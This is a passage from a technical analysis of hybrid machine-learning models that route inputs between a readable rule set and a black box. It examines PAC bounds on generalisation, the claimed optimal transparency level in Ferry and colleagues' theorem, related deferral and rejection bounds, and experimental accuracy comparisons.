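Dividing δ equally among the ten possible requirements, from zero one-colour blocks to nine, adds ln 10 / 0.05, or 46 records, to each row of the table and makes all ten guarantees hold at once. If the learner then finds a colouring that fits the sample and has four one-colour blocks, 536 records are enough, even though it was free to return any colouring. If it finds only colourings with no one-colour blocks, it needs 606. A penalty on deferral can therefore reduce overfitting, but only if the learner finds a transparent hybrid that fits the data. A hard minimum on transparency restricts the learner to the smaller class from the start.

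### When simplicity starts to cost accuracy

In the table, the fully transparent model needs the fewest records. The bound improves with every block sent to the simple part, as long as some function in the smaller class is still perfect. With real data, this can't continue indefinitely, because the simple part eventually has to give the same label to cases that need different ones.

The approximation error of a class of functions is the lowest true error that any function in the class can achieve, and more training data can't reduce it. A learned model usually has a higher error, because training on a finite sample may not select the best function in the class. Simplifying the class tends to reduce this excess error but may increase the approximation error.

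Suppose a rule covers 100 people in the training data, whom a black box divides into 20 subgroups of five. The black box predicts the majority label in each subgroup, while the rule assigns everyone the majority label among all 100. The true rate of re-offending is 70% in every subgroup, so the best possible prediction is "re-offence" for everyone, with an error of 30%.

With 100 records, the rule almost certainly learns this prediction. The black box has only five records per subgroup, and the chance that at least three of those five people did not re-offend is 16%. When that happens, it predicts "no re-offence" for the subgroup and is wrong for 70% of new cases there. Its average training error is only 25.4%, because it fits the chance variation in each small subgroup, but its average true error is 36.5%. Replacing it with the rule lowers the true error by 6.5 percentage points.

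Now suppose the true rate is 30% instead of 70% in some of the subgroups. The rule gives these exceptions the wrong label. The black box's average error stays at 36.5% because it learns each subgroup separately. With three exceptions among the 20 subgroups, the rule's error is about 36%, which is still slightly better. With four, its error is about 38%, and the black box is better.

The rule and the black box are equally accurate when the share of exceptions equals the chance that the black box gets a subgroup wrong. That chance falls as data accumulate. With 15 records per subgroup instead of five, it is 5%, so one exception in 20 is enough to make the two equally accurate. More data therefore favour the black box in this example, because the rule has less overfitting to prevent.

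The most accurate hybrid uses rules for groups of inputs where exceptions are rare and the black box has little data, and it uses the black box for the rest. The optimal level of transparency therefore balances approximation error against complexity. It can be at either extreme. If exceptions are rare everywhere, rules should handle every input, and if exceptions are common everywhere, the black box should.

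When Ferry and colleagues raised the minimum transparency in HybridCORELS-Pre, the rules made more training errors, and the lowest error that any hybrid with those rules could reach also rose. But this lowest error assumes a best-case black box, so the result doesn't show at what point broad rules become less accurate than a real black box on new cases.

### Deferral to regions where the black box has overfitted

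The rules can reduce overfitting by taking inputs away from the black box, but the way most hybrids choose those inputs can work against this. Heile and colleagues point out that a black box may appear especially accurate on some part of the data only because of chance patterns in the sample. A simple model can't match that apparent accuracy, so training tends to send those inputs to the black box.

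For example, in the group of 100 people, where the true rate is 70% in every subgroup, the rule makes about 30 training errors and the black box about 25. Schwartz and colleagues decide whether to defer a tree leaf by comparing these two counts, after adding β to the black box's count for each deferred record. The group therefore goes to the black box for any β below 0.046. Based on the training errors, deferral should prevent nearly five errors per 100 people, but on new cases it adds between six and seven.

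The problem is worst when the black box reproduces every training label. Its training error is then zero, so a leaf defers to it whenever the leaf's error rate is above β. This rule is the same as Chow's reject option with a penalty of β for each rejection. The black box's accuracy on new data no longer affects the decision, so a group whose outcomes are split almost evenly goes to the black box even if no model can predict them.

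Schwartz and colleagues prune their trees to reduce overfitting, which removes splits that save too few training errors. But if the black box learned from the same records, its error rate still looks lower than it really is after pruning, and a leaf may still send inputs to it for the wrong reason. Requiring a minimum level of transparency limits how many inputs can go to the black box, but doesn't ensure that the right ones do.

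#### Test errors on deferred inputs

Heile and colleagues report test errors for single trees that can defer to a black box. They compare the inputs that the tree answers with those that it defers:

| Data set | Tree's error on inputs it answers | Black box's error on deferred inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pol | 0.07% | 6.6% |
| Phishing | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Bike | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Churn | 3.0% | 14.2% |
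| Wine | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Jasmine | 14.0% | 32.4% |
| RL | 16.6% | 24.3% |
| Heloc | 25.6% | 36.4% |
| COMPAS | 31.6% | 36.2% |

The black box has a higher error than the tree on all nine data sets. The ratio of their errors is largest where the tree is nearly perfect on the inputs it keeps, and on Phishing the black box's error is about 17 times the tree's. On COMPAS their errors differ by less than five percentage points.

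Heile and colleagues present these figures as a sign that the black box generalises poorly on deferred inputs. But these inputs are also harder, because a tree that defers sensibly keeps the easy cases. The black box would therefore have a higher error on deferred inputs even without overfitting. The table doesn't show what the tree's error would have been on those inputs, so we can't tell whether deferring them was a mistake.

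Comparing the black box's training error with its test error, separately for deferred and other inputs, would give better evidence. A much wider gap for deferred inputs would suggest that the black box had memorised training data. Even then, the two explanations overlap, because a flexible model has more random variation to memorise when outcomes are noisy. Its apparent advantage over a rule is therefore greatest in the groups that are hardest to predict.

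#### Held-out predictions

Judging the black box on held-out records would correct its misleading training errors but leave less data for training it. Out-of-fold prediction is a compromise that uses every record for both purposes:

1. Divide the training records into, say, five parts.
2. Train a black box on four parts and record its predictions for the fifth.
3. Repeat this until every record has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
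4. Fit the rules or the tree using these predictions.
5. Train the final black box on all the records.

In the group of 100, suppose each part contains one person from every subgroup. Each temporary black box then learns from four people per subgroup, and its expected error on the fifth is 38.6%. This estimate is slightly too high, since the final model learns from five people per subgroup and has an error of 36.5%. But it is much closer than the training error of 25.4%, and it leads to the right decision to keep the rule.

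Heile and colleagues tried this kind of prediction with Multistage Defer Trees on six data sets, and it did not improve average test accuracy on any of them. Accuracy was the same on one, 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points lower on four, and 1.0 point lower on California, a housing data set.

There are several possible reasons. Their method already gives weight to records near the deferred region, which is meant to reduce the same problem. They also chose the penalty on deferral by its accuracy on validation data, so a setting that sent too many inputs to an overfitted black box would have scored badly. And out-of-fold predictions correct only the black box's error estimates. The tree's splits and labels are still fitted to the training records, so its errors look too low by comparison, and it may keep inputs that should have been deferred.

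## How does the PAC argument arrive at an optimal transparency level?

The grid examples compared hybrids by counting functions, and transparency mattered only because it affected those counts. Ferry and colleagues derive a PAC bound that includes the transparency C, then look for the value of C that makes the bound tightest, which they call the "sweet spot".

### Theorem 1

The theorem in the March 2023 preprint concerns a learner that picks a black box from a finite class H_c and a simple model from a much smaller finite class H_s. These classes contain |H_c| and |H_s| functions, respectively. The learner has M training records, drawn independently from one population, and returns a hybrid with the fewest possible training errors. The theorem assumes the realizable case, in which some hybrid is right about every input, so the learner's hybrid makes no training errors.

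Suppose the learner knows the right region Ω in advance, meaning a region for which a perfect hybrid exists. Let C be its transparency and ε the highest true error that the user will accept. The probability that the learned hybrid has a true error above ε is then at most

B = |H_c| × (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + |H_s| × (1 − C + Ce^(−ε))^M − (|H_c| − 1) × C^M − (|H_s| − 1) × (1 − C)^M.

B has the role that δ had in the earlier guarantees.

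The first term bounds the probability that a bad black box fits every record sent to it. A record outside Ω tests the black box and multiplies this bound by e^(−ε), while a record inside Ω doesn't test it and multiplies the bound by 1. The expression in brackets is the average of these two factors. The second term does the same for the simple model, which only records inside Ω can test. The last two terms correct for samples that fall entirely inside or entirely outside Ω.

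If the learner doesn't know the region, the limit is the sum of B over all candidate regions, each with its own C.

For any C strictly between 0 and 1, B falls towards zero as M grows. Ferry and colleagues conclude that hybrids are PAC-learnable, which means that a learner with enough data will probably find an accurate one. The summed version needs every candidate region to have a C strictly between 0 and 1, because an empty region alone adds at least 1 to the sum. The sum is also the same whichever region the learner chooses, so it can't be used to identify the best region. The argument for an optimal transparency therefore depends on the version with a known region.

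### The proof

The proof bounds the probability that some hybrid with a true error above ε fits the whole training sample. If no such hybrid fits, the learner can't return one.

1. **Fix the region.** Hold Ω constant and consider only hybrids that use it.
2. **Split the sample.** Each record falls in Ω with probability C, so the number m that do so follows a binomial distribution. The probability of a particular m is (M choose m) × C^m × (1 − C)^(M−m). The m records inside Ω can test only the simple model, and the other M − m can test only the black box.
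3. **Set aside the extremes.** With probability (1 − C)^M, no record falls in Ω and the sample contains no evidence about the simple model. With probability C^M, every record falls in Ω and there is no evidence about the black box. In both cases the proof uses 1 as the limit on the chance of failure, which is always true.
4. **Divide the blame.** The hybrid's true error is C × (the simple model's error inside Ω) + (1 − C) × (the black box's error outside Ω). This is a weighted average, so it can exceed ε only if at least one of the two errors exceeds ε.
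5. **Test each part separately.** By the bound for finite classes, the chance that some simple model with an error above ε inside Ω fits all m records there is at most |H_s|e^(−εm). For the black box, the corresponding limit is |H_c|e^(−ε(M−m)). The chance that at least one of these things happens is no more than the sum of the two limits.
6. **Average over m.** Weight this sum by the probability of each m from 1 to M − 1, and add the two extreme cases from step 3.

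The binomial theorem simplifies the last step. For the simple model, the average of e^(−εm) over all values of m from 0 to M equals (1 − C + Ce^(−ε))^M. That average includes the case m = 0, which step 3 has already covered, so the proof subtracts its contribution, |H_s| × (1 − C)^M, and adds the (1 − C)^M from step 3. These two terms combine into the last term of B. The terms for the black box are derived in the same way.

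When the region is unknown, the learner can fail only if, for at least one candidate region, a bad hybrid fits the sample. The chance of this is at most the sum of the chances for the individual regions.

### Too few records on one side

At C = 0, the formula becomes

B = |H_c|e^(−εM) + |H_s| − (|H_s| − 1) = 1 + |H_c|e^(−εM).

No probability is above 1, so this limit gives no information, however many records there are. The same is true at C = 1, where the limit is 1 + |H_s|e^(−εM). Ferry and colleagues list this as a limitation of the theorem, which is trivial unless both parts receive some inputs. The extra 1 comes from step 3, which allows for an untested simple model even when that model has no inputs to answer.

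Close to either end, the bound is weak because one part has too few records. The example that Ferry and colleagues use for their plots shows how many it needs. Their simple models are decision trees of depth 3 on 200 yes-or-no features. Such a tree has seven questions and eight leaves. There are 200 choices for the first question, 199 for each of the two on the next level, 198 for each of the four below those, and two labels for each leaf. This gives

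|H_s| = 2^8 × 200 × 199² × 198⁴, or about 3.1 × 10^18.

The black box comes from any class that is N times as large, so |H_c| = N|H_s|.

With ε = 0.05 and 100 records in Ω, the limit in step 5 on the chance that a bad tree fits them all is |H_s|e^(−5), or about 2 × 10^16. The limit drops below 1 only when at least 852 records fall in Ω, and with 1,000 records it is 0.0006. A black box with N = 100 needs somewhat more records, since its limit with 1,000 records outside Ω is still 0.06.

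When only a small share of the data falls in Ω, the whole sample has to be very large to supply enough records there. This table gives the number of training records that bring B down to 0.05, for N = 100 and ε = 0.05:

| Transparency | Records needed | Part that needs most of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,323 | Simple model |
| 25% | 3,716 | Simple model |
| 48% | 1,970 | Both about equally |
| 75% | 4,091 | Black box |
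| 90% | 10,265 | Black box |

At these settings, the bound has an optimum at about 48% transparency. This is close to half because the number of records each part needs depends on the logarithm of its class size. The black box's class is 100 times as large as the rules' class, but its logarithm is only slightly larger, at 47.2 compared with 42.6.

Step 4 makes the ends of the table worse than necessary. At 10% transparency, a simple model that is wrong on 30% of its inputs adds only three percentage points to the hybrid's error, but the proof counts it as a possible failure if it is wrong on more than 5% of them.

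### Choosing among equivalent regions

The table only compares requirements. We can use them to choose a region only if several regions allow a perfect hybrid. Ferry and colleagues point out that this can easily happen, because hybrids with different regions can make identical predictions.

Suppose the true colouring of the 36-square grid has exactly six 2×2 blocks of a single colour. The simple part can colour any of these blocks correctly, and the black box can colour any square. Each block can go to either part, which gives 2^6 = 64 possible regions for the simple part. The 64 resulting hybrids all compute the same function, but their transparency ranges from 0 to 67%.

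Training error can't decide between these regions, because the learner can reach zero errors with any of them. Ferry and colleagues propose to pick the region with the tightest bound. But B depends on ε, and one region might have the lower bound at ε = 0.05 and another at ε = 0.2. They therefore add up B over all error levels and compare regions by the area under the curve,

area = ∫ B dε, from ε = 0 to ε = 1.

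They would use the region with the smallest area. In the example with depth-3 trees, they plot the area against C for various values of N and M, and it dips at an intermediate transparency.

The source of the dip is easiest to see by integrating the limits from step 5. The integral of e^(−εm) from 0 to 1 is (1 − e^(−m))/m, which is close to 1/m unless m is very small. A part's contribution to the area is therefore roughly the size of its class divided by the number of records that test it. With plenty of records on both sides, the area divided by |H_s| is about

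(1/M) × (N/(1 − C) + 1/C).

The first fraction grows as C approaches 1 and few records are left for the black box, while the second grows as C approaches 0 and few are left for the simple model. Their sum is lowest at C = 1/(1 + √N).

For N = 10 and M = 1,000, the areas are as follows:

| Transparency | Area divided by \|H_s\| |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.031 |
| 10% | 0.021 |
| 24% | 0.017 |
| 50% | 0.022 |
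| 75% | 0.041 |
| 90% | 0.102 |

The lowest of these is at 24%. But the formula gives even smaller areas at exactly 0% and 100%, 0.010 and 0.001 respectively, because the limit of 1 from step 3 is tiny compared with |H_s|. The dip at 24% is the lowest point only if we exclude the two ends and the regions extremely close to them.

### How the optimum moves with N and M

Ferry and colleagues report that a larger N lowers the best transparency, which they explain by saying that a more complex black box needs more of the data to avoid overfitting. The approximate formula shows the same trend, with an optimum of 24% for N = 10, 9% for N = 100 and 3% for N = 1,000. With plentiful data, the formula's optimum is always below 50% because H_c is larger than H_s.

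The other trend is that more data raises the best transparency. Ferry and colleagues reason that even a small share of a large sample is enough to train the black box without overfitting. Calculating the area for N = 100 gives a weaker pattern, in which more data raises the optimum only while records are scarce. The optimum rises from 9.0% with 50 records to 10.0% with 100, then falls to 9.2% with 1,000 and settles at 9.1%.

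Both trends differ from those in the example of the 100 people in 20 subgroups. There, extra data favoured the black box, and a more complex black box, with more and smaller subgroups, would have strengthened the case for the rule. The theorem differs because it assumes a perfect simple model exists for every region under comparison. Broad regions then have no approximation error, so the comparison depends only on how many records each part gets and how large its class is.

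The optimal transparency also depends on the criterion. For depth-3 trees with N = 100, the area is smallest at a transparency of about 9%, but the requirement for a 5% error is lowest near 48%. Both figures come from the same bound, B, but the area depends mostly on values of ε near zero, where B is enormous. At ε = 0 it is about 3 × 10^20, although any bound above 1 is uninformative. In that range B is proportional to the class sizes, so a black box class 100 times as large has a much greater effect than the logarithm of its size would suggest.

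### The caveats

Ferry and colleagues advise practitioners to take their plots "with a grain of salt". They acknowledge that the theorem's strong assumptions may not hold in practice, and that the exact position of the sweet spot doesn't indicate the best transparency in a real application, where only experiments can show whether an optimum exists. They still hope that the bound captures how hybrids generalise, and they find the suggestion of an optimum interesting in itself.

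They caution that the bound uses the true C, which a user can only estimate by counting records. This is a minor problem if the region is fixed beforehand. With 6,150 records, as in COMPAS, the estimate would be within 1.3 percentage points of the true value at least 95% of the time.

The looseness of the bound is more serious. Ferry and colleagues attribute it to repeated use of the union bound, which uses the sum of several events' probabilities as an upper limit on the probability that at least one of them happens. The proof applies the union bound over the regions, the black boxes and the simple models. The sum exceeds the true probability whenever the events overlap, as they do when many functions are nearly the same.

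For the grid with four one-colour blocks fixed in advance and ε = δ = 0.05, counting the distinct colourings gave a requirement of 393 records. Theorem 1, with |H_c| = 2^36, |H_s| = 2^4 and C = 4/9, requires 1,018. About 404 of the extra 625 records are needed because the theorem also counts the black box's colours inside Ω. The other 221 are needed mainly because the black box has to reach an error of 5% on its own region using only five-ninths of the records. If the learner has to choose the four blocks, the theorem requires 1,194 records, compared with 490 from direct counting.

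The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024, with a more cautious abstract than the 2023 preprint's. In the preprint's abstract, Ferry and colleagues called the existence of a sweet spot a consequence of the PAC guarantee. In the journal abstract, they wrote that the guarantee "indicates" a sweet spot, which suggests that sending inputs to a simple model can act as regularisation. The abstract on Laberge's website mentions the bound but not the sweet spot.

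### Sweeping over transparency levels

Ferry and colleagues use the theorem to recommend training hybrids at many levels of transparency and comparing them, since some may generalise better than others. This advice doesn't depend on where the dip is or on the criterion used to find it.

They also cite the bound as a reason for the two penalties in the training objective, λ for the complexity of the simple part and β for deferral. The β penalty falls steadily as transparency rises, so by itself it always pushes towards more transparency. Any intermediate optimum has to come from the errors of the hybrids at each level.

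A hard minimum on transparency works better than a penalty for sweeping across a range of levels. Schwartz and colleagues showed with their seven records that a penalty can skip some of the best trade-offs. For HybridCORELS-Post, Ferry and colleagues set the minimum at 10% to 90% in ten-point steps, then at 92.5%, 95% and 97.5%.

A sweep can also cause overfitting, because with a dozen levels and many settings at each, the hybrid that scores best on the validation records may do so partly by chance. Ferry and colleagues therefore use those records only to select the hybrids that no other hybrid beats on both accuracy and transparency. They then measure the selected hybrids on a separate test set, so a peak at some intermediate transparency has to appear again on records not used for the selection.

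## Does the PAC argument establish that an optimum exists?

Theorem 1 doesn't establish that some intermediate transparency gives the most accurate hybrid. Under the same assumptions, a simpler calculation gives a stronger guarantee that is the same at every level of transparency. The dip that Ferry and colleagues found is still meaningful if the goal is instead to keep the error low inside Ω and outside it separately.

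### A bound with no dip

Suppose again that the learner knows Ω and that some hybrid with this region is right about every input. There are |H_c| × |H_s| ways to pair a black box with a simple model. If a pair has a true error above ε as a hybrid, it gets M independent records right with a probability of at most e^(−εM). The chance that at least one such pair fits the whole sample is therefore at most

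D = |H_c| × |H_s| × e^(−εM).

This is the standard bound for finite classes, applied to whole hybrids instead of to each part. It doesn't depend on C, because the chance that a random record reveals a mistake depends only on the hybrid's overall error rate. If a hybrid is wrong on 5% of all inputs, that chance is 5%, whether the mistakes are all in Ω or all outside it.

Theorem 1 has two main terms and two small edge terms. Call the main terms a and b, and write q for e^(−ε):

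a = |H_c| × (C + (1 − C)q)^M and b = |H_s| × (1 − C + Cq)^M.

Multiplying them gives

ab = |H_c| × |H_s| × (q + C(1 − C)(1 − q)²)^M.

The expression in brackets is at least q, so ab is at least D. Two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal, so ab, and therefore D, is at most (a + b)²/4. If a + b is 1 or less, D is at most a quarter of a + b. If a + b is 0.05, D is at most 0.000625.

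The edge terms don't change the conclusion. For a sample with m records in Ω, the proof of Theorem 1 adds the limits |H_s|e^(−εm) and |H_c|e^(−ε(M−m)). Their product is D for every m, so their sum is at least 2√D. When all the records are on one side, the proof uses 1 instead. If D is below 1, both 2√D and 1 are larger than D. The theorem's full bound B is at least the average over all these cases, so it is larger than D too. If D is 1 or more, B is at least 1 and gives no information.

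For the depth-3 trees with N = 100 and 1,856 records, D guarantees an error of at most 5% with 95% confidence at any transparency level from 0% to 100%. Theorem 1 requires 1,970 records at the transparency level where it needs the fewest, and about five times as many at 10% or 90% transparency.

If the learner doesn't know the region, the direct bound becomes D times the number of candidate regions. An empty region among the candidates does no harm to this bound, but it makes the summed version of Theorem 1 useless.

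A flat bound doesn't prove that transparency has no effect on overfitting. Counting only distinct hybrids, as in the grid of 36 squares, gives a bound that depends on transparency. But that bound kept improving up to full transparency, so it has no intermediate optimum either.

### The step that creates the dip

The dip comes from step 4 of the proof, which treats a hybrid as a possible failure if either part's error on its own region exceeds ε, even when that region is too small to affect the total error much.

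It is possible to examine the parts separately without creating a dip. Let the simple model's mistakes affect at most a share x of all inputs, and the black box's mistakes at most ε − x. A simple model that exceeds its allowance gets a random record wrong with a probability above x, whatever the size of Ω. The same reasoning applies to the black box, so the chance of failure is at most

|H_s|e^(−xM) + |H_c|e^(−(ε−x)M).

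The number of records needed again does not depend on transparency. For the depth-3 trees, allocating x of about 2.4 of the five percentage points of error to the simple model makes 1,943 records sufficient at any transparency where both regions are larger than their allowances. At 10% transparency, the simple model may then be wrong on up to 24% of its inputs and the black box on up to 2.9%, whereas Theorem 1 requires 5% or less from both.

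### A guarantee for each region

The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − B, the simple model's error inside Ω and the black box's error outside it are both at most ε. This strict standard is right for some purposes, and a shortage of records on either side makes it harder to meet.

Suppose there are 1,000 training records and the transparency is 2%, so that about 20 records fall in Ω. A rule that is wrong for 10% of the people there has a 12% chance of getting all 20 right. Among 100 such rules, about 12 would look perfect. Choosing one of them would add only 0.2 percentage points to the hybrid's overall error, but one in ten of the people it covers would get a wrong prediction, which would matter to a hospital that wants to certify its rules separately.

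Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) describe a line of work on selective classification that also measures errors this way. The model may decline to answer, and its loss is divided by its coverage to give the error on the inputs it answers. Frost and colleagues use a similar mistake rate for rule lists, and their guarantee for new data is also weaker for narrow regions.

Theorem 1 gives hybrids a small advantage when the goal is to limit error both inside and outside a region Ω. If Ω contains 48% of the population and the error must be at most 5% in each part, the same method of proof requires about 2,120 records when the black box answers everyone and 1,970 when the simple model handles Ω. The hybrid needs fewer records because the simple model comes from a smaller class. These figures assume that the black box could also be perfect by itself.

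However, if the goal is only an overall error of 5%, the standard bound for the black box alone requires 1,004 records. Someone who uses a black box for everyone has no reason to split the population in two and require accuracy on each part. The theorem therefore doesn't show that adding a simple part makes the whole system more accurate. The count of distinct hybrids is better evidence that a simple part can reduce overfitting, but it doesn't show that an intermediate level of transparency is best.

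### Two locations for the optimum

Someone who wants a guarantee for each region must still choose which error level matters. Ferry and colleagues avoid this choice by using the area under B, which depends mostly on error levels where B is far above 1.

By this measure, the best transparency for N = 10 and 1,000 records is 24%. At that transparency, half of the area comes from error levels below about 0.12%, where B is more than 10^19. Less than one part in 10^18 comes from error levels where B is below 1.

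A more useful criterion is the lowest error level at which the bound becomes informative. With many records, the simple model's term falls below 1 when ε is about ln|H_s| / (CM), and the black box's term does so when ε is about ln|H_c| / ((1 − C)M). The bound isn't informative until both have happened. That comes earliest when the two levels are equal, which gives

C = ln|H_s| / (ln|H_s| + ln|H_c|).

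For the depth-3 trees, the two criteria give very different answers:

| N | Transparency with the smallest area | Transparency where B becomes informative earliest |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.46 |

With N = 10 and 1,000 records, the bound is informative only for errors above 19% at 24% transparency, and from about 9% at 49% transparency. With N = 1,000, the area is smallest at about 3% transparency, where only about 31 of the 1,000 records fall in Ω. B is then above 1 at every error level, so the theorem guarantees nothing at the transparency that minimizes the area.

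Replacing every value of B above 1 with 1 before calculating the area would move the optimum close to the last column. But the value in that column depends on the sizes of the example's two classes, so it doesn't justify splitting the population in half. If ln|H_c| were ten times ln|H_s|, the optimum would be 1/11, or about 9%. For a random forest and a short rule list, the formula could give an even lower value.

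### What happens without a perfect hybrid?

All these calculations assume that some hybrid makes no errors. That is false for COMPAS, where people with identical features had different outcomes. Hoeffding's inequality gives a guarantee without this assumption. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true error of every function in a finite class H exceeds its training error by at most

√((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2M)).

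We call this the margin. With 4,920 records (80% of the COMPAS data), the depth-3 classes with N = 100, and δ = 0.05, counting all pairs gives a margin of 9.7 percentage points at every transparency level.

Applying the inequality to each part separately makes the margin depend on C. The table below compares the larger of the two regional margins with the margin for the whole hybrid, which is the average of the two, weighted by region size. The comparison leaves out the small uncertainty in C.

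| Transparency | Larger regional margin | Margin for the whole hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30.7 points | 8.5 points |
| 48% | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| 95% | 32.2 points | 8.3 points |

The larger regional margin dips at about 48%, as in Theorem 1, but the margin for the whole hybrid peaks there. Near either end, one part makes nearly all the predictions, so only that part's capacity to overfit matters much. In the middle, both parts have plenty of opportunity to fit chance patterns.

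The peak isn't evidence that half-transparent hybrids are the least accurate, because the margins leave out the training error and any benefit the black box gets from having fewer inputs to fit. But the same data and classes can produce either a best or a worst transparency, depending on whether the user cares about each region or the total.

### Unknown regions and training in stages

Theorem 1's dip also depends on knowing the region before seeing any labels. Several regions might allow a perfect hybrid, but a learner without the labels can't tell which. HybridCORELS uses the labels to choose its rules, and the rules determine the region. In the direct bound, this choice adds ln(number of regions)/ε to the number of records needed at every transparency, which raises the whole line without changing its shape.

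There is little published criticism of the theorem. Frost and colleagues say that Ferry and colleagues use a PAC argument to bound accuracy but don't bound coverage. They are right about the theorem, which takes C as given and doesn't guarantee that a perfect hybrid with high transparency exists. The hard minimum in HybridCORELS partly fills this gap, but only on the training data. Frost and colleagues don't discuss the dip.

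The theorem also assumes that the learner searches all pairs of models together, which no method for rule-based hybrids does exactly. The bounds still apply to a hybrid trained in stages if it fits every record, because they hold for all pairs at once. The Hoeffding version applies even if the hybrid doesn't fit every record. However, training in stages may not find the pair with the lowest training error.

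Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues studied the size of that loss for learning to defer, in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022). Their staged learner first trains a classifier for average accuracy, without regard to the expert, and then trains a rule for when to defer. Their joint learner chooses both together. They measure each class by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If d_h is the dimension of the classifiers and d_r that of the deferral rules, they prove that the worst-case gap in error is

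- at least 1/(d_h + 1), whichever classes with these dimensions the designer uses, and
- at most d_r/d_h, if the designer uses the classes best suited to staged training.

A classifier class of dimension 9 can therefore lose at least 10 percentage points on some population with some expert, and a class of dimension 99 can lose at least one point. In a hybrid, the readable model can take the classifier's role and the black box the expert's. Readable models are simple by design, so training one without regard to the black box can lead to a large loss. These are worst cases, and Schwartz and colleagues found much smaller differences on real data between trees grown with and without a black box in mind.

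### Bounds for rejection and deferral

Researchers studying related systems have derived bounds that don't require a perfect model or a known region. Most of these bounds use Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random labels on a sample. It averages zero for a single function and is 1 for a class that can produce every labelling of the sample.

Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection* (2016), analyse a learner that chooses a predictor and a separate rejection rule from the same data. A wrong prediction costs 1 and a rejected input costs c. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true average cost is at most

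training cost + complexity of the predictors + (1 + c) × complexity of the rejection rules + √(ln(1/δ) / (2M)).

The share of inputs that the learner rejects affects the training loss but not the complexity terms. If c is 0.2 and the complexities are 0.05 and 0.03, those terms add 0.086 whether the learner rejects 5% of inputs or 95%. The direct bound for hybrids has the same pattern, but this bound doesn't assume zero error. But each rejected input carries a fixed penalty here, so the bound doesn't cover a second model that might overfit on the rejected inputs.

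In learning to defer, an expert handles the inputs that the classifier passes on. The bound in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) depends on the complexities of the classifier and the deferral rule and on the expert's error. If the expert never makes a mistake, the bound reduces to that of Cortes and colleagues with c = 0.

Charusaie and colleagues give a later bound for joint learning in which one complexity term depends on a much smaller sample, whose size is half the expected number of records the expert gets wrong. With 1,000 records and an expert who is wrong 10% of the time, that is 50 records. Data is scarce here too, but the shortage is of expert mistakes rather than of inputs in a small region. The bound has no term for the share of inputs deferred.

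Both deferral bounds require the expert's behaviour to be independent of the training sample, so they don't account for overfitting by the expert. A black box meets this condition if it was trained on other records, but not if it was trained on the same ones.

### Cascades, where the share does matter

The closest published analysis to a hybrid with two trained parts is DeSalvo, Mohri and Syed, in *Learning with Deep Cascades* (2015). A deep cascade is a decision tree whose leaves can contain complex classifiers instead of fixed labels. A hybrid is a cascade with two leaves, one for the simple model and one for the black box. In the short form of their bound, the true error is at most the training error, plus a cost for each leaf, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The cost of a leaf is the smaller of

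- four times the Rademacher complexity of the leaf's classifiers combined with the tests that lead to it, and
- the share of all training records that reach the leaf and get the right label there.

A very complex classifier can therefore have a low cost if few records reach it. For a simple example, suppose that four times the complexity is 0.08 for the rules and 0.60 for the black box, and that neither makes any training errors. The costs are then as follows:

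| Transparency | Cost of the rules | Cost of the black box | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 100% | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |

The total rises slightly at first, because the hybrid now has two parts that can overfit, and then falls until the rules handle every input. Transparency limits overfitting in this bound, but an intermediate optimum can arise only if the rules start making training errors as they take on harder inputs. Theorem 1 assumes a perfect hybrid, so it leaves out this tradeoff between approximation error and complexity.

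The penalty is low at 90% transparency because sending 10% of inputs to a black box can lose at most ten percentage points of accuracy, however badly the black box overfits. The training error already includes the black box's mistakes, so adding the share of inputs it gets right amounts to assuming that it will be wrong about every input it receives. *Random Composite Forests*, by De Salvo and Mohri, extends this type of bound to problems with more than two labels.

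DeSalvo and colleagues also used their bound to choose how many records to send deeper into the tree. They built cascades of support vector machines with up to four levels, tried routing fractions from 10% to 100% at each level, and kept the cascade with the lowest bound. They compared it with a single support vector machine on five data sets of 351 to 1,000 records. The cascade's test error was significantly lower on two data sets, German credit (25.6% against 29.7%) and splice (17.5% against 20.5%), and significantly higher on a third (20.9% against 19.5%). The other two differences were not significant.

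These cascades had no interpretable part, but the experiment is a fair test of using a bound to choose the split. DeSalvo and colleagues multiplied the bound's complexity term by 0.01, 0.1 or 1 and picked the multiplier with the lowest validation error, so the amount of routing depended on held-out data as well as on the theory.

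## Do hybrid models match or beat the black box in experiments?

The theory leaves open whether an intermediate level of transparency gives the best accuracy, so this has to be tested in experiments. Experiments can test whether rules can handle a large share of the inputs without lowering accuracy, and whether a hybrid can be more accurate than its black box alone. Equal accuracy is enough to justify a hybrid wherever people value a readable decision. For an intermediate level of transparency to be optimal, the hybrid has to be more accurate than both the black box and a fully interpretable model.

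Published experiments support equal accuracy on many data sets. The evidence for higher accuracy comes mainly from COMPAS, and it is weak.

### Equal accuracy at high transparency

Ferry and colleagues compared their two versions of HybridCORELS with Hybrid Rule Set and Companion Rule List, using the same three data sets and three kinds of black box as in their α experiment. They randomly split each data set five times into 60% training, 20% validation and 20% test data, and averaged the test results. All four methods chose from the same pool of candidate rules, so differences in their results come from how they search.

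On Adult and ACS Employment, HybridCORELS reached a transparency of about 70% with the same accuracy as the black box, whichever kind of black box it used. It did at least as well as the two older methods almost everywhere. The exception was HybridCORELS-Pre on ACS Employment at transparencies above 85%. The table shows each method's most accurate hybrid with 60% to 80% transparency on one split of ACS Employment, with AdaBoost as the black box:

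| Method | Rules | Transparency | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Rule Set | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Companion Rule List | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS-Post | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS-Pre | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |

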